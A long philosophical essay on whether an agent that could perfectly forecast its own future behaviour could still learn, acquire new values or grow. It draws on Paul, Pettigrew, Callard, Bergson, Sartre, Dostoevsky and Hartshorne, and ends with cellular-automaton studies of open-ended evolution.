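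Suppose its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents as n grew. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader who kept selling these shares would receive 20 cents for each and pay out 10 cents on average, and his profits would grow without limit. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. Once the slow process has calculated a particular digit, the price of its share goes to $1 or $0.

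The logical inductor has then learned something by thinking, and it could foresee much of this. It could expect its credence of 0.1 to become 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, which average to 0.1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a similar theorem, that logical inductors don't expect their later beliefs to be wrong on average in any particular direction.

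The paper adds that an agent can satisfy this condition without trusting its later self. For example, it might think that its later credence in a claim is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, but that it will be 0.9 only if the claim is false. Its present credence of 0.5 matches the average of the two, yet it expects its later self to be misled in both cases. A further theorem rules this out for logical inductors, at least approximately.

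These results hold only in the long run, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit may be very long. Someone could ruin all of a logical inductor's beliefs on the twenty-third day, and it would still count as a logical inductor if it eventually recovered. Their algorithm is also far too inefficient to use, but it shows that an agent can have coherent expectations about what it will learn by thinking, even when the answer already follows from what it knows.

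### Foreseeing one's own skill

A similar argument applies to some abilities. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who found he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could make the same moves, and so play at least as well. People who can't play that well therefore can't predict all its moves. They can still be confident that it will win, and the stronger they believe it is, the more confident they will be.

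Suppose the stronger player is the agent itself, a year from now. If it can already work out what it would play next year in any position, fast enough to use in a game, it already plays as well as it will then. If it can't, it can still predict how much it will improve. Under the usual chess rating system, a player rated 200 points above her opponent scores about 76% on average. So a player who expects to gain 200 points in a year can predict that she would then score about 76% against her present self, without knowing any of the moves her present self would miss.

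The argument works only where there is room for improvement. *What is Vinge's principle?* contrasts chess with tic-tac-toe, in which even a superintelligent computer could not find a new strategy. Someone who has mastered tic-tac-toe can predict that she will still play perfectly in ten years, but she won't have improved.

It also requires the agent to know what it *would* do in any position, and the ten-year record contains only what it *will* do. The agent can read today all the moves it will make in a tournament game it wins in year five, but they will be of little use against an opponent who replies differently. An agent that found the record on a shelf would therefore still have most of its chess to learn. But if the agent worked out the record itself, its self-model can presumably also calculate how it would play in year five against other opponents, and the agent can use those moves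 now.

In chess, knowing the right move is enough to be able to play it, which isn't true of physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

### What a complete record leaves to learn

Suppose that on Friday an agent will open a sealed envelope, read out the number inside and go to lunch. It knows only that the number is between 1 and 1,000. Today it can be certain that it will open the envelope, that it will then know the number, and that it will go to lunch whatever the number is. But if it were also certain that it would read out 417, and it trusted its eyesight, it could infer today that the number is 417 and would no longer have the number to learn on Friday.

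Other forecasts would reveal only part of what the agent will learn. Suppose that, instead of reading the number out, the agent will press a blue button if the number is even and a red one if it is odd. If the agent is certain it will press the blue button, it can rule out the 500 odd numbers, but it still has to find out which of the 500 even numbers is in the envelope.

So learning rules out a certain forecast of what the agent will do afterwards only if the agent could work out from that forecast everything it was going to learn. If the agent will look at the number, tell nobody and never act on it, a complete record of its behaviour won't contain the number. The agent could then predict everything it will ever do and still learn the number on Friday, but only because knowing the number won't affect its behaviour.

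## Can an agent foresee the values it will come to hold?

According to the reflection principle, an agent that foresees what it will believe, and trusts its later judgement, should already believe it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that no such principle holds for values. He compares the agent to someone making decisions for a group. If she relies on her own beliefs about the world, the other members can't complain, because everyone wants those beliefs to be accurate and she has done her best to make them so. But if she relies on her own tastes, they can complain that theirs are different. A man who learns that he will prefer golf to football at sixty hasn't learned that golf is better, and he can go on preferring football until then.

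This assumes that values can't be right or wrong. If there are moral facts, a hunter who foresees that he will come to think hunting wrong may be foreseeing that he will discover one, and perhaps he should stop hunting now. But the assumption is plausible for many changes of taste and priority, so an agent might foresee such a change in full without going through it early. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can foresee some of the largest changes at all.

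### Becoming a parent

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a couple deciding whether to have their first child. They follow the usual advice to imagine what having a child would be like for them and compare it with remaining childless. Paul argues that a decision made this way isn't rational, whichever option they choose.

Paul's argument starts from Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which her books could not teach her. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that a person has to have it to know what it is like. A first taste of Vegemite is another example for most people outside Australia.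 A *personally* transformative experience changes what it is like to be someone, perhaps by replacing the things she cares about most. Tasting Vegemite rarely does this, but Paul thinks that having a first child usually transforms people in both ways.

To calculate which option has the higher expected value, the couple must put at least a rough value on being parents. Paul argues that they can't, because so much of that value depends on what being a parent is like. Rules for choosing without knowing the odds don't help either. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might use it to choose steak over an unusual seafood dish, because he knows from experience how unpleasant bad seafood can be. But someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't apply the rule to it. She can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible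 outcomes, but she doesn't know how intense either would be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about what being a parent is like. Paul answers that caring for the sibling may then have been the transformative experience. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good enough imagination could start from the experience of babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. This seems less promising for someone born deaf who wants to know what hearing is like.

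Another reply grants that people can't know what the experience will be like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. The next person has no idea what she will see, but it is still rational for her to look. So a person can know that an experience will be good without knowing what it will be like.

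### What a perfect forecast would add

Paul allows for something similar. In a footnote, she accepts that Mary might learn from her complete science which beliefs and desires seeing red will cause in her. Paul also imagines a woman whose perfect physical duplicate has a child first and reports back. The duplicate probably couldn't tell the woman what having a child was like, but could tell her what value to put on the experience, and the woman could then use ordinary decision theory. Paul sets these cases aside because real people have no such help, but a perfect self-predictor would have it.

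Suppose the ten-year record shows that the agent will have a daughter in year three, turn down a job abroad to stay near her, let two old friendships lapse, and tell its brother in year eight that it has no regrets. The agent can infer much about its future preferences from this. Pettigrew notes that some decision theorists think a person's preferences consist in how she would choose between options. If they are right, the record shows every preference the agent will act on, but it still doesn't show what holding its daughter will be like for the agent.

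Pettigrew thinks that ordinary people can choose rationally without knowing what values they will come to hold. Parents may not be able to convey what parenthood is like, but they can say how much they value it. In his simplified example, 10% of parents value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. A woman who has no reason to think herself unusual can use these percentages as her own probabilities. Her expected value for becoming a parent is then (0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0 to her, she should remain childless. A perfect self-predictor would know how much it would come to value parenthood, so it could use that single figure instead of averaging over three.

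Paul objects that someone who decides from statistics about other people isn't deciding for herself. Her example is Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but remains childless because of the statistics. The objection has less force against a perfect self-predictor, because its prediction would come from its own future and not from other people's lives. But the agent would still be relying on a report that its daughter will matter enormously to it, before it could see why.

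In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul instead suggests deciding by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. Pettigrew finds it arbitrary to count the value of discovery and ignore everything else that matters. Paul's suggestion also depends on ignorance, since nobody can discover what she already knows. An agent with the record would already know much of who it will become, but it could still choose to have a child to discover what that is like. If it had worked out the record by simulating itself, and the simulation had felt the same as the real experience, it would already know this too.

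### Weighing present and later values

McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, separate two obstacles to choosing a transformative experience: a person's preferences will change, and she can't predict how. A perfect forecast removes only the second. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives the example of someone who knows he will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single. He is certain of his later preferences but still doesn't know what to do.

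Pettigrew's solution, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. For each option, he multiplies the value each self gives it by that self's weight, then adds up the results.

Consider a woman who lives in a city and is thinking of moving to a farm. At present she values staying at 7 and moving at 3, but when she is sixty she will value staying at 2 and moving at 9. Let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her later self. The options are then worth

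staying: 7*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 5*w*

moving: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

Moving is better when 9 − 6*w* is greater than 2 + 5*w*, or when *w* is below 7/11 (about 0.64). If she gives both selves equal weight, moving is worth 6 and staying 4.5, so she should move.

This calculation assumes that her values will change wherever she lives, but it may be that only life on the farm would change them. In that case, if she stays, she will still value the city at 7 when she is sixty. Pettigrew's rule judges each option by only the selves that would exist if she took it, so staying is worth 7 whatever the weights are. Moving is better only when *w* is below 1/3, and with equal weights she should stay. She therefore also needs to know what she *would* value if she chose differently, which a record like the agent's doesn't show.

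The cut-off also depends on how she compares the strength of her present and later preferences. Doubling the later self's figures to 4 and 18 leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but raises the cut-off from 0.64 to 0.78. Pettigrew proposes ways to put both selves' preferences on a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether any such method succeeds is an open question.

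Pettigrew also admits that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely the possible outcomes are described. He imagines deciding whether to adopt Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. At every stage of his life he will value being her parent at 2 overall and not being her parent at 1, so it seems he should adopt her. But his feelings about the two temperaments will shift as he learns which she probably has. When he applies the rule separately to each way that Sophie's temperament and his values might turn out, with equal weights, adopting her is worth 0, so it seems he shouldn't. This problem would disappear if he were certain how each option would turn out, because each would then have only one course of events to consider. So Pettigrew's rule doesn't require ignorance of how the options will turn out, and it would work better for an agent without that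 ignorance.

Paul has objected that Pettigrew treats a person's later selves as if they were other people. Some people do see their later selves that way. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will then abandon his ideals. He asks his wife, if that happens, to think of him as no longer existing. In Pettigrew's terms, he gives his present self a weight of 1. He could be certain that he would lose his ideals, and foresee exactly how he would later defend his estates, without yet having a landowner's values.

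### Growing into a value

The Russian dreads his later values, but other people work towards theirs, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. According to *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, other philosophers had assumed that a person decides to be changed and the change then takes its own course. Callard thinks that aspirants bring about the change themselves, usually over a long time. Thomason's review of her book, *Aspiration*, gives parenthood as an example. People who decide to have a child have often spent years imagining being parents and have watched other people's children, so the decision is only one moment in a longer process.

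A student might take a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music more than she does. She listens for the sake of the music's value, but she grasps that value only in part. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic" and says that someone who acts on them knows that her appreciation is defective. If the class goes well, the student grows by coming to grasp the value she was listening for.

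A person can describe a taste exactly without sharing it. A wine merchant who dislikes sweet wine may know which dessert wines a customer will love, what she will say about each and how much she will pay. He could even write her tasting notes for her. Similarly, an aspirant may be able to foresee the values she will acquire before she holds them. One objection is that a student who already knew exactly what was so good about a piece of music would value it already and have nothing to aspire to, but she could know what she will come to love in it without loving it yet.

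The student could be like the merchant. Suppose her record shows that in five years she will play the same string quartet every evening, and includes an essay she will write about its slow movement. She can read the essay today, agree with every remark about the harmony, and still be bored by the quartet. In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) argues that people often come to value something by experiencing it, and that in many cases no report of the reasons could have given them the same appreciation.

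But some reports do change what people value. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh wants to write a novel but knows that writing it will raise her literary standards so much that she will think the novel is bad. If she read her future criticisms today, she might start to notice the clumsy dialogue they describe, and her standards would begin to rise before she had written a page. The agent that will give up its religion after an argument could likewise change early. Changes of value are therefore more likely to survive complete foresight if they depend on experience rather than on reasons that someone can write down.

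People can know what it is like to have a value and still not have it, so the merchant might not like sweet wine even if he knew how it tasted to his customer. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band and cared deeply about expressing emotion. Now she wants to study particle physics and no longer cares about the emotional side of life. She presumably remembers what it was like to care, but the memory doesn't make her want to join a band.

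Callard could answer that someone who truly grasps a value is moved by it, so neither Blandine nor the merchant has the grasp that an aspirant seeks. A complete grasp of a value would then include having it, but a forecast of behaviour doesn't provide such a grasp. On this reading, the aspirant must lack full appreciation of the value, but she could still know her future. The student could know everything she will do and say in five years and still have to listen to the quartet many times before she loved it.

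The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits only intellectually and have no real desire to engage in them. Many music students already enjoy some of what they hear and want to enjoy more. Reading the essay she will later write might win such a student over, so the more of a value someone already has, the more likely reading about the rest is to complete the change early.

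### Opting, converting and drifting

Aspiration is gradual and deliberate, but values can also change in other ways. The subtitle of *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) names three: opting, converting and drifting. Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. By opting she means making a big decision, one that changes the core of a person's beliefs and desires and can't be undone. *Opting*, her earlier abstract in German, contrasts opting with conversion on one side and with drifting, or being carried along, on the other.

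Someone can opt while knowing what values he will acquire. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring too, but he was happy. He had correctly predicted his later preferences and had not wanted them, yet once he had them, he apparently approved of them. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could judge whether he chose rightly, since the man he was and the man he became would give different answers. A more detailed forecast would neither have settled this question nor prevented the change.

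Ullmann-Margalit mentions non-religious conversions too, such as those of people who converted to communism or away from it. In the New Testament, Saul is on his way to Damascus to arrest Christians when he has a vision and becomes one himself. Suppose that before he left, he had read about the vision and every sermon he would later preach. If the sermons had persuaded him, he would have converted then. But if only the vision could convert him, he could have read them all, thought them nonsense, and set out for Damascus as planned.

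Drifting seems to be the only one of the three that requires the person not to know where she is going. Love can begin this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone smiles at a new acquaintance, then they have coffee, and later dinner. None of these steps transforms her, but decades later she finds that the relationship has changed what she wants and how she sees the world. If she had read about those decades before the first coffee, she might still have gone and changed just as much, but she wouldn't have been drifting, because she would have known where she was going.

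Small steps can also be deliberate. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people make big decisions more reasonably by approaching them gradually. For example, a couple might live together before they marry, to find out whether the marriage would work while they can still turn back. A perfect self-predictor would already know whether it was going to marry its partner, but it might still need the time living together to grow fond of them.

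## Does going beyond oneself require an unknown future?

Growing fond of someone takes time, even for an agent that knows it will happen. The French philosopher Henri Bergson (1859–1941) thought that living things always need time, because they use it to create what did not exist before, including their own characters. In *The Possible and the Real* (1930), he considers a universe whose every future state someone could calculate. He compares those states to the pictures on a reel of film, which all exist side by side before anyone runs it, and he sees no reason why such a film should run. This is similar to the worry that, given the ten-year record, it is hard to see what the ten years add.

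Philosophers often call it self-transcendence when a person goes beyond what she has been. Bergson thought this requires a future nobody can foresee. Jean-Paul Sartre, Fyodor Dostoevsky and Charles Hartshorne also linked self-transcendence to an open future, but they disagreed about what the self goes beyond, and a correct forecast would undermine some of their views more than others.

### Living Peter's life in advance

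In *Time and Free Will* (1889), Bergson accepts that people can predict what others will probably do. Someone who says that a friend will very likely refuse a bribe is mainly judging the friend's present character. Bergson rejects only infallible foresight, and he argues against it by imagining Peter, who has a serious decision to make, and Paul, a philosopher who may live centuries earlier. Paul knows everything that will lead up to the decision and must predict with certainty what Peter will choose.

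To predict what Peter will do, Paul needs to know how strongly each of Peter's feelings will influence him. Peter feels how strong his grief is without having to measure it. Paul has only a description of the grief, so he must also decide how much weight to give it. Bergson argues that Paul could get this weight right only if he already knew what Peter would do, as a novelist knows how a story ends, but that is what Paul is supposed to predict.

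Paul could instead go through the grief himself. He can't skip the dull days, because he can't tell which days are unimportant until he knows the decision. He can't shorten the grief by even a second, because its effects build up for as long as it lasts. To meet these conditions, he must live Peter's whole life, in the same body and at the same moments, so Bergson concludes that he is Peter. When he reaches the decision, there is nothing left to foresee, and he still has to make it.

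Astronomers can predict eclipses because a short calculation can cover centuries without losing anything they need. Bergson imagines a spirit that makes every movement in the universe twice as fast. The equations for eclipses would stay the same, but he thinks people would sense that they had experienced less than usual that day. He also thinks a feeling that lasted half as long would be a different feeling.

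It isn't clear that they would sense anything. If their brain processes doubled in speed along with everything else, the day would presumably seem as long as ever. Bergson assumes that consciousness would not speed up with the brain, which is much of what he needs to prove. Without that assumption, a computer could run through all of Peter's grief a thousand times faster than Peter does, and someone could read off his decision before he made it. The simulated Peter would still have had to go through the grief. So the argument may show only that a full prediction takes as much work as living through the events, not that it must come too late. Krumm and Müller suggested something similar about John and his omelette, without relying on any theory of time.

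Even that drawback is uncertain, since Lloyd's wife could predict his order from his earlier lunches. Bergson would answer that no deep feeling recurs in exactly the same form, so earlier cases are never a sure guide to the next. This is a reason to doubt that such forecasts are infallible, but they might still nearly always be right.

When Peter tries to predict his own future, he has one advantage over Paul, because he directly feels how strong his present feelings are. But he can't yet feel the ones he will have in six years. On Bergson's view, he could learn their exact strength only by having them now, and they would then change him as they were going to, so the prediction would make the change happen earlier without preventing it.

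### Tomorrow's great play

During the First World War, a journalist asked Bergson how he pictured the great play of tomorrow. Bergson replied that if he knew what it would be, he would write it. The journalist seemed to believe that the play already existed as a possibility, and that a philosopher might be able to find it. Bergson told him that the play was not yet possible, but that once someone had written it, it would become true that it had been possible all along.

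Bergson resolves this apparent paradox by separating two meanings of "possible". In one sense, *Hamlet* was possible before Shakespeare because nothing prevented it, but nobody could have worked out from this what the play would contain. Similarly, we know that nobody will cross the line while the gate at a level crossing is shut, but we can't work out who will cross when it opens. In the other sense, *Hamlet* existed beforehand as a complete idea that only needed someone to make it real. Bergson finds this absurd, because a mind that had the complete idea would already have created the play. A forerunner who foresaw it would have to think and feel everything that Shakespeare thought and felt, and would therefore be Shakespeare.

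The last step goes too far, since an actor can memorize *Hamlet* without having lived Shakespeare's life. But the rest of the argument resembles MacIntyre's story about the wheel, and it implies, though Bergson doesn't draw this conclusion, that foreseeing a creation in full doesn't stop anyone from creating it. If an agent works out its own record and finds the text of a play it will write in year eight, it has already composed the play. The agent will only have to type it in year eight, because something new came into the world eight years earlier, when the agent worked out the text.

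Hindsight can make new things look more foreseeable than they were. *Bergson on Possibility and Novelty* (Sinclair, 2014) discusses another of Bergson's examples, the Romantic writers. After they had appeared, readers began to notice romantic features in earlier classical literature, and it was tempting to think that anyone could have predicted Romanticism. Similarly, a woman who becomes a nurse at forty may then find signs of it in her childhood.

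Other remarks of Bergson's suggest that an event would contain something new even if it had been forecast exactly. He describes going to a meeting when he knows who will be there, where they will sit and what they will discuss. They say what he expected, yet the whole meeting strikes him as unique, as if an artist had drawn it in a single stroke. He finds the same thing in his own deliberate acts. He has foreseen them, because he intended them, but each still has an original form when it happens.

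By this standard, the ten years covered by the record would still contain plenty of novelty, because the record lists only behaviour and every moment would still have its own feel. But if even a predictable meeting has this kind of novelty, it can't be what distinguishes someone who is growing from someone who is not. Sinclair finds the meeting a less than convincing illustration, although he sees that Bergson is trying to find novelty in the most routine experiences.

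Sinclair also distinguishes unforeseeable outcomes from absolutely new ones, while Bergson conflates them. An outcome can be unforeseeable and still develop out of what came before, as when something matures. An absolutely new outcome would have no such connection with the past. Bergson sometimes writes as if creation were absolutely new, but his argument about the possible shows only that no one can conceive the outcome beforehand. The outcome could still have developed out of the past. A block of marble may have the power to become a particular statue, and a sculptor the skill to carve it, even though no one can yet picture the result.

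A person's growth seems to need only this more modest kind of novelty. A man may have the capacity to be a patient father before anyone can describe the father he will be. If he suddenly acquired a character unconnected to anything he had been, we might wonder whether *he* had grown at all.

### The gambler's resolution

Bergson thinks the self goes beyond a past that it carries with it, while Sartre (1905–1980) thinks it goes beyond every fact about itself. *Being and Nothingness* (1943) starts from a contrast between things and conscious beings. A thing is simply what it is. Even a storm only moves matter around without reducing the amount, and nothing counts as destroyed until a witness compares the result with what was there before. Possibilities exist only for conscious beings, who are always partly concerned with what they are not yet.

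In an extract entitled *The Encounter with Nothingness*, Sartre describes walking along a narrow mountain path with no guardrail. He is afraid that a stone will slip under him, so he watches the ground and keeps away from the edge. Then he realises that although his horror of falling is a reason to be careful, nothing makes him go on being careful, and he could still throw himself over. Sartre calls this feeling anguish, and distinguishes it from fear, which concerns what the world might do to him. Similarly, a soldier fears the bombardment, but he feels anguish when he tries to foresee whether he will hold out under it.

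A gambler feels anguish about his past. Yesterday he decided, freely and sincerely, never to play again. Today he walks up to the gaming table expecting his resolution to stop him, but he finds only the memory of having decided. The thought of ruining himself and disappointing his family moved him yesterday, but it will not keep him from playing today unless he makes it matter to him again. He has to decide again, and he is as exposed to temptation as he was before he first decided.

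One objection is that the gambler feels free only because he doesn't know what is causing his behaviour. Sartre replies that in discussing anguish he was describing what it is like to be conscious of freedom, not proving that freedom exists. The description holds whatever the causes turn out to be. He adds that a man who suspected hidden causes in himself would feel fear, as he might of a loose stone, because he would be treating himself as a thing.

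This defends the description but leaves open whether the gambler is free. In the same passage, Sartre also makes the bolder claim that nothing that now exists can strictly determine what the gambler will be. A forecast correctly derived from the past and the laws of nature would refute that claim. It would not refute the claim that no fact about the gambler can take the place of his choosing, because the forecast is one more fact about him.

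Suppose the gambler reads in his record this morning that he will play tonight and lose the rent. The entry won't make him play, and as Hieronymi argued, evidence that one will do something isn't a decision to do it. Now suppose the entry says that he will walk away. It can't make him leave any more than his resolution could, so unless something else keeps him from the table, he will still have to decide tonight to leave it.

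Sartre calls evading such decisions bad faith. His best-known example is a waiter whose movements are a little too precise, as if he could be a waiter in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell. A gambler who says "the record shows that I'm a gambler, so there is nothing to decide" does much the same. But the gambler can also deceive himself by insisting that a hundred nights at the table have nothing to do with him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Paul Sartre*, a person avoids bad faith by choosing as someone who is both factual and transcendent. So Sartre gives the agent no reason to avoid reading its record, as long as it doesn't use the record as an excuse.

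Foreknowledge would probably change how the freedom felt. A soldier who knew he would hold out could no longer wonder whether he would, but he could still be aware that no one else would do it for him.

A perfect self-predictor could have transcendence in Sartre's sense without changing at all, so it does little to answer the worry about change. Sartre's transcendence consists in not being bound by what one has been, and people have it whether or not they ever learn anything or come to care about anything new. A gambler who renews his resolution to quit every evening for forty years goes beyond his past each time, but he ends up where he started.

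### A table of everything one will want

The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), whom critics call the Underground Man, considers something very like the ten-year record. He is a forty-year-old retired civil servant arguing with people who expect science to discover the laws of human desire and then list everyone's future acts in something like a table of logarithms. He imagines someone proving to him that he could not have avoided making a certain rude gesture, or making it with that particular finger. He says an educated man could then calculate his own life thirty years ahead.

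He hates this idea because nobody would want to want things according to a table. People would stop wanting anything and become piano keys played by the laws of nature. He therefore predicts that they will do stupid and harmful things just to show they are not piano keys, and that if the table covers those things too, they will go mad on purpose.

The Underground Man wants to go beyond any formula for his desires, especially the formula that he always wants what is good for him. He thinks he can do so only while nobody has the complete formula. But his defiance also follows a formula. Anyone who has listened to him briefly can predict that he will reject whatever they tell him about himself, just as an engineer can predict what a contrarian device will do. Going mad is also a poor way to escape prediction. If the table of his future actions includes his reading it and going mad, then going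 mad fulfils the prediction, and he can defy it only by staying sane.

The Underground Man can still prove a forecast about a particular act wrong by reading it and doing the opposite, but this hasn't helped him change. After about twenty years of living like this, he is hard to predict in small things but the same in large ones, and he complains that he has never managed to become anything, not even an insect. His claim that people would stop wanting if their choices could be predicted is also doubtful, since Hieronymi's bride is certain that she will marry and doesn't want it any less.

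The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin (1895–1975) saw something deeper than spite in the Underground Man. In *Problems of Dostoevsky's Poetics* (1929), he argued that Dostoevsky's heroes are unfinalisable, meaning that no one else can give a complete and final account of them while they are alive. They can always respond to what others say about them, and their response may make it out of date. The Underground Man tries to anticipate everything anyone could say about him so that he can keep the last word.

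One of Bakhtin's examples is Makar Devushkin, the poor clerk in Dostoevsky's first novel. He reads Gogol's story *The Overcoat*, recognises his own life in its hero, and is deeply offended. He is upset because someone has summed him up completely, as if he had no more to say, not because the story is inaccurate. He is somewhat like the reader of Goldman's book of life, though the story he reads is about another man.

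In another example, from *The Brothers Karamazov*, a humiliated army captain named Snegiryov tramples on two hundred roubles he badly needs. Alyosha Karamazov explains to his friend Lise why the captain did it and why he is certain to take the money the next day. Lise asks whether it isn't contemptuous to dissect a man's soul and decide so confidently what he will do. Alyosha's forecast is good, and the captain later accepts the help.

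Lise objects to two people deciding what the captain is like without including him. This is a complaint about how they treat him, and it holds however accurate their forecast is. Bakhtin also makes the stronger claim that there is always something in a person that only they can reveal, in a free act. If this means that no outsider can ever predict what someone will reveal, a correct forecast would count against it. But if it means only that the captain hasn't accepted the money until he accepts it himself, Alyosha can still know beforehand that he will.

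Self-prediction seems to escape at least part of Bakhtin's objection, because nobody is passing judgement from outside. But an agent that reads its record as a finished description of someone may treat itself the way Alyosha treated the captain. The record also has to account for the agent's response to reading it, which any fixed-point forecast already does.

### A God who surpasses himself

The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne (1897–2000) thought that even God goes beyond himself. As a process theist, he took events to be more basic than lasting things and held that God changes as new events occur. In *The Divine Relativity* (1948) he called God the "self-surpassing surpasser of all". He meant that nothing else could ever be greater than God, but that God will be greater tomorrow than he is today because there will be more for him to know and love.

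This seems to conflict with God's omniscience. Hartshorne answered that God knows everything there is to know, and that the details of the future do not exist yet. Suppose a woman may take up the cello next year. According to Hartshorne, "she will take it up" is true only if she does so in every future that is still possible, and "she won't" is true only if she does so in none. If she takes it up in some but not others, both statements are false, and the whole truth, which God knows, is that she may or may not.

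Hartshorne's logic has an awkward consequence. If a man says in January that the woman will take up the cello, and she does in June, most of us would say he was right. Hartshorne has to say that the man's statement was false in January if the matter was still open then. Hartshorne could reply that the man made a lucky guess about something unsettled, and that we call him right only because of how things turned out.

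Hartshorne's God can still be certain that he will always exist, that he will know whatever happens, and that he will become greater than he is now. He is like the chess player who expects to gain 200 rating points without knowing which moves she will find. But he could never perfectly forecast all his responses to the world, because they depend on what creatures freely decide. If he could, he would have nothing to learn and so, in this respect, no way to surpass himself.

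A God who knows the present completely can grow only if the future is undetermined. In a deterministic world, he could work out the whole future from the present, as Laplace's intelligence could. An ordinary chess player doesn't need an undetermined future, because she can improve by working out what already follows from the rules.

Classical theists, such as Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century, deny that God needs to grow. Aquinas argued that whatever changes gains something it did not have before, and that a being that already has every perfection has nothing to gain. Knowing the future is no obstacle for such a being, because it doesn't wait for the future to arrive. Aquinas compared God to someone on a height who sees a whole road at once, while a traveller on the road can't see those who come behind him. Bergson used almost the same picture, a road seen from a mountain top, to describe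 the mistake of treating time as space.

Hartshorne replied that it may be impossible to have every perfection. There is no largest number, and there may be no greatest possible amount of beauty or joy, so any being, however great, could still have more. He also argued that knowledge depends on what it is about. If a bird sings this morning, God knows that it sang, and if it had stayed silent he would have known something different. So at least part of what God is could have been otherwise. Aquinas had denied that such relations make any difference to God. He compared God to a column that comes to be on an animal's other side when the animal walks round it, although only the animal has changed. Hartshorne thought this got the comparison backwards, because God is the knower and so resembles the animal, which is affected by seeing the column, while the column isn't affected by being seen.

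If the classical theists are right, a being perfect in every way loses nothing by not growing. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a perfect self-predictor, which is perfect only in its knowledge of what it will do. Its record may correctly show, in full detail, that it will still be losing its temper with its daughter in year nine.

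## Must an open-ended process be unpredictable?

Hartshorne thought that God could surpass himself for ever. A finite machine that follows one fixed rule can't, because it must eventually repeat itself. For example, a ring of ten cells running Wolfram's Rule 30 has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so within 1,024 steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence for ever.

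This limit hardly matters for a person, who is in no danger of running out of new states in ten years.

A process with unlimited room can avoid repetition without growing. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats a number, yet anyone can predict its millionth output. Open-ended change has to produce new *kinds* of state, which the counting program doesn't do. Researchers have proposed several definitions that would exclude such a program, and unpredictability is central to some of them.

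### Outlasting the loop

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, looked for open-endedness in finite systems. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment", which in their experiments are usually both just rings of cells. To count as open-ended, the organism must meet two conditions. Unbounded evolution requires its states or its rules to continue without repeating for more than 2ʷ steps, the limit for an isolated ring of the same width, w cells. Innovation requires it to go through a sequence of states that no isolated ring of that width could produce under a single fixed rule.

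The second condition excludes a narrow strip of a very wide Rule 30 pattern. The strip might not repeat for a long time, but only because cells outside it keep feeding in new colours while the rule stays the same. An organism therefore has to change its own rule as it runs, and Adams and colleagues tried three ways to make this happen.

In the first, the new rule depends on the organism's state, its current rule and the environment's state. At each step, a program counts how often each three-cell pattern occurs in the organism and in the environment. If a pattern occurs in the organism and is at least as common there as in the environment, the program flips the rule's output for that pattern. In one example, a four-cell organism follows Rule 30 next to a six-cell environment. Only the pattern black-white-black meets both conditions, and flipping its output turns Rule 30 into Rule 62.

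In the second, the environment alone sets the rule. It has eight cells, and an elementary rule has eight entries, so the program copies the cells' values into the rule. In the third, there is no ring of cells outside the organism, and each entry in the rule has an even chance of being reversed at every step.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs in which the organism met both conditions.

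| Organism's width | Own state, environment of equal width | Own state, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

When the environment alone or chance set the rule, successes became rare as the organism got wider, and the researchers found none at a width of eight. Adams and colleagues conclude that only the first mechanism keeps working at larger sizes. Rings of three to seven cells are weak support for that conclusion, especially as the figures for equal widths fluctuate and those for the wider environment also fall. But the results do count against the idea that unpredictability makes a process open-ended. Chance was the only mechanism that nobody could have predicted,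 and it did worst at the two largest widths. Every run driven by chance ended with the organism flickering at random between all black and all white.

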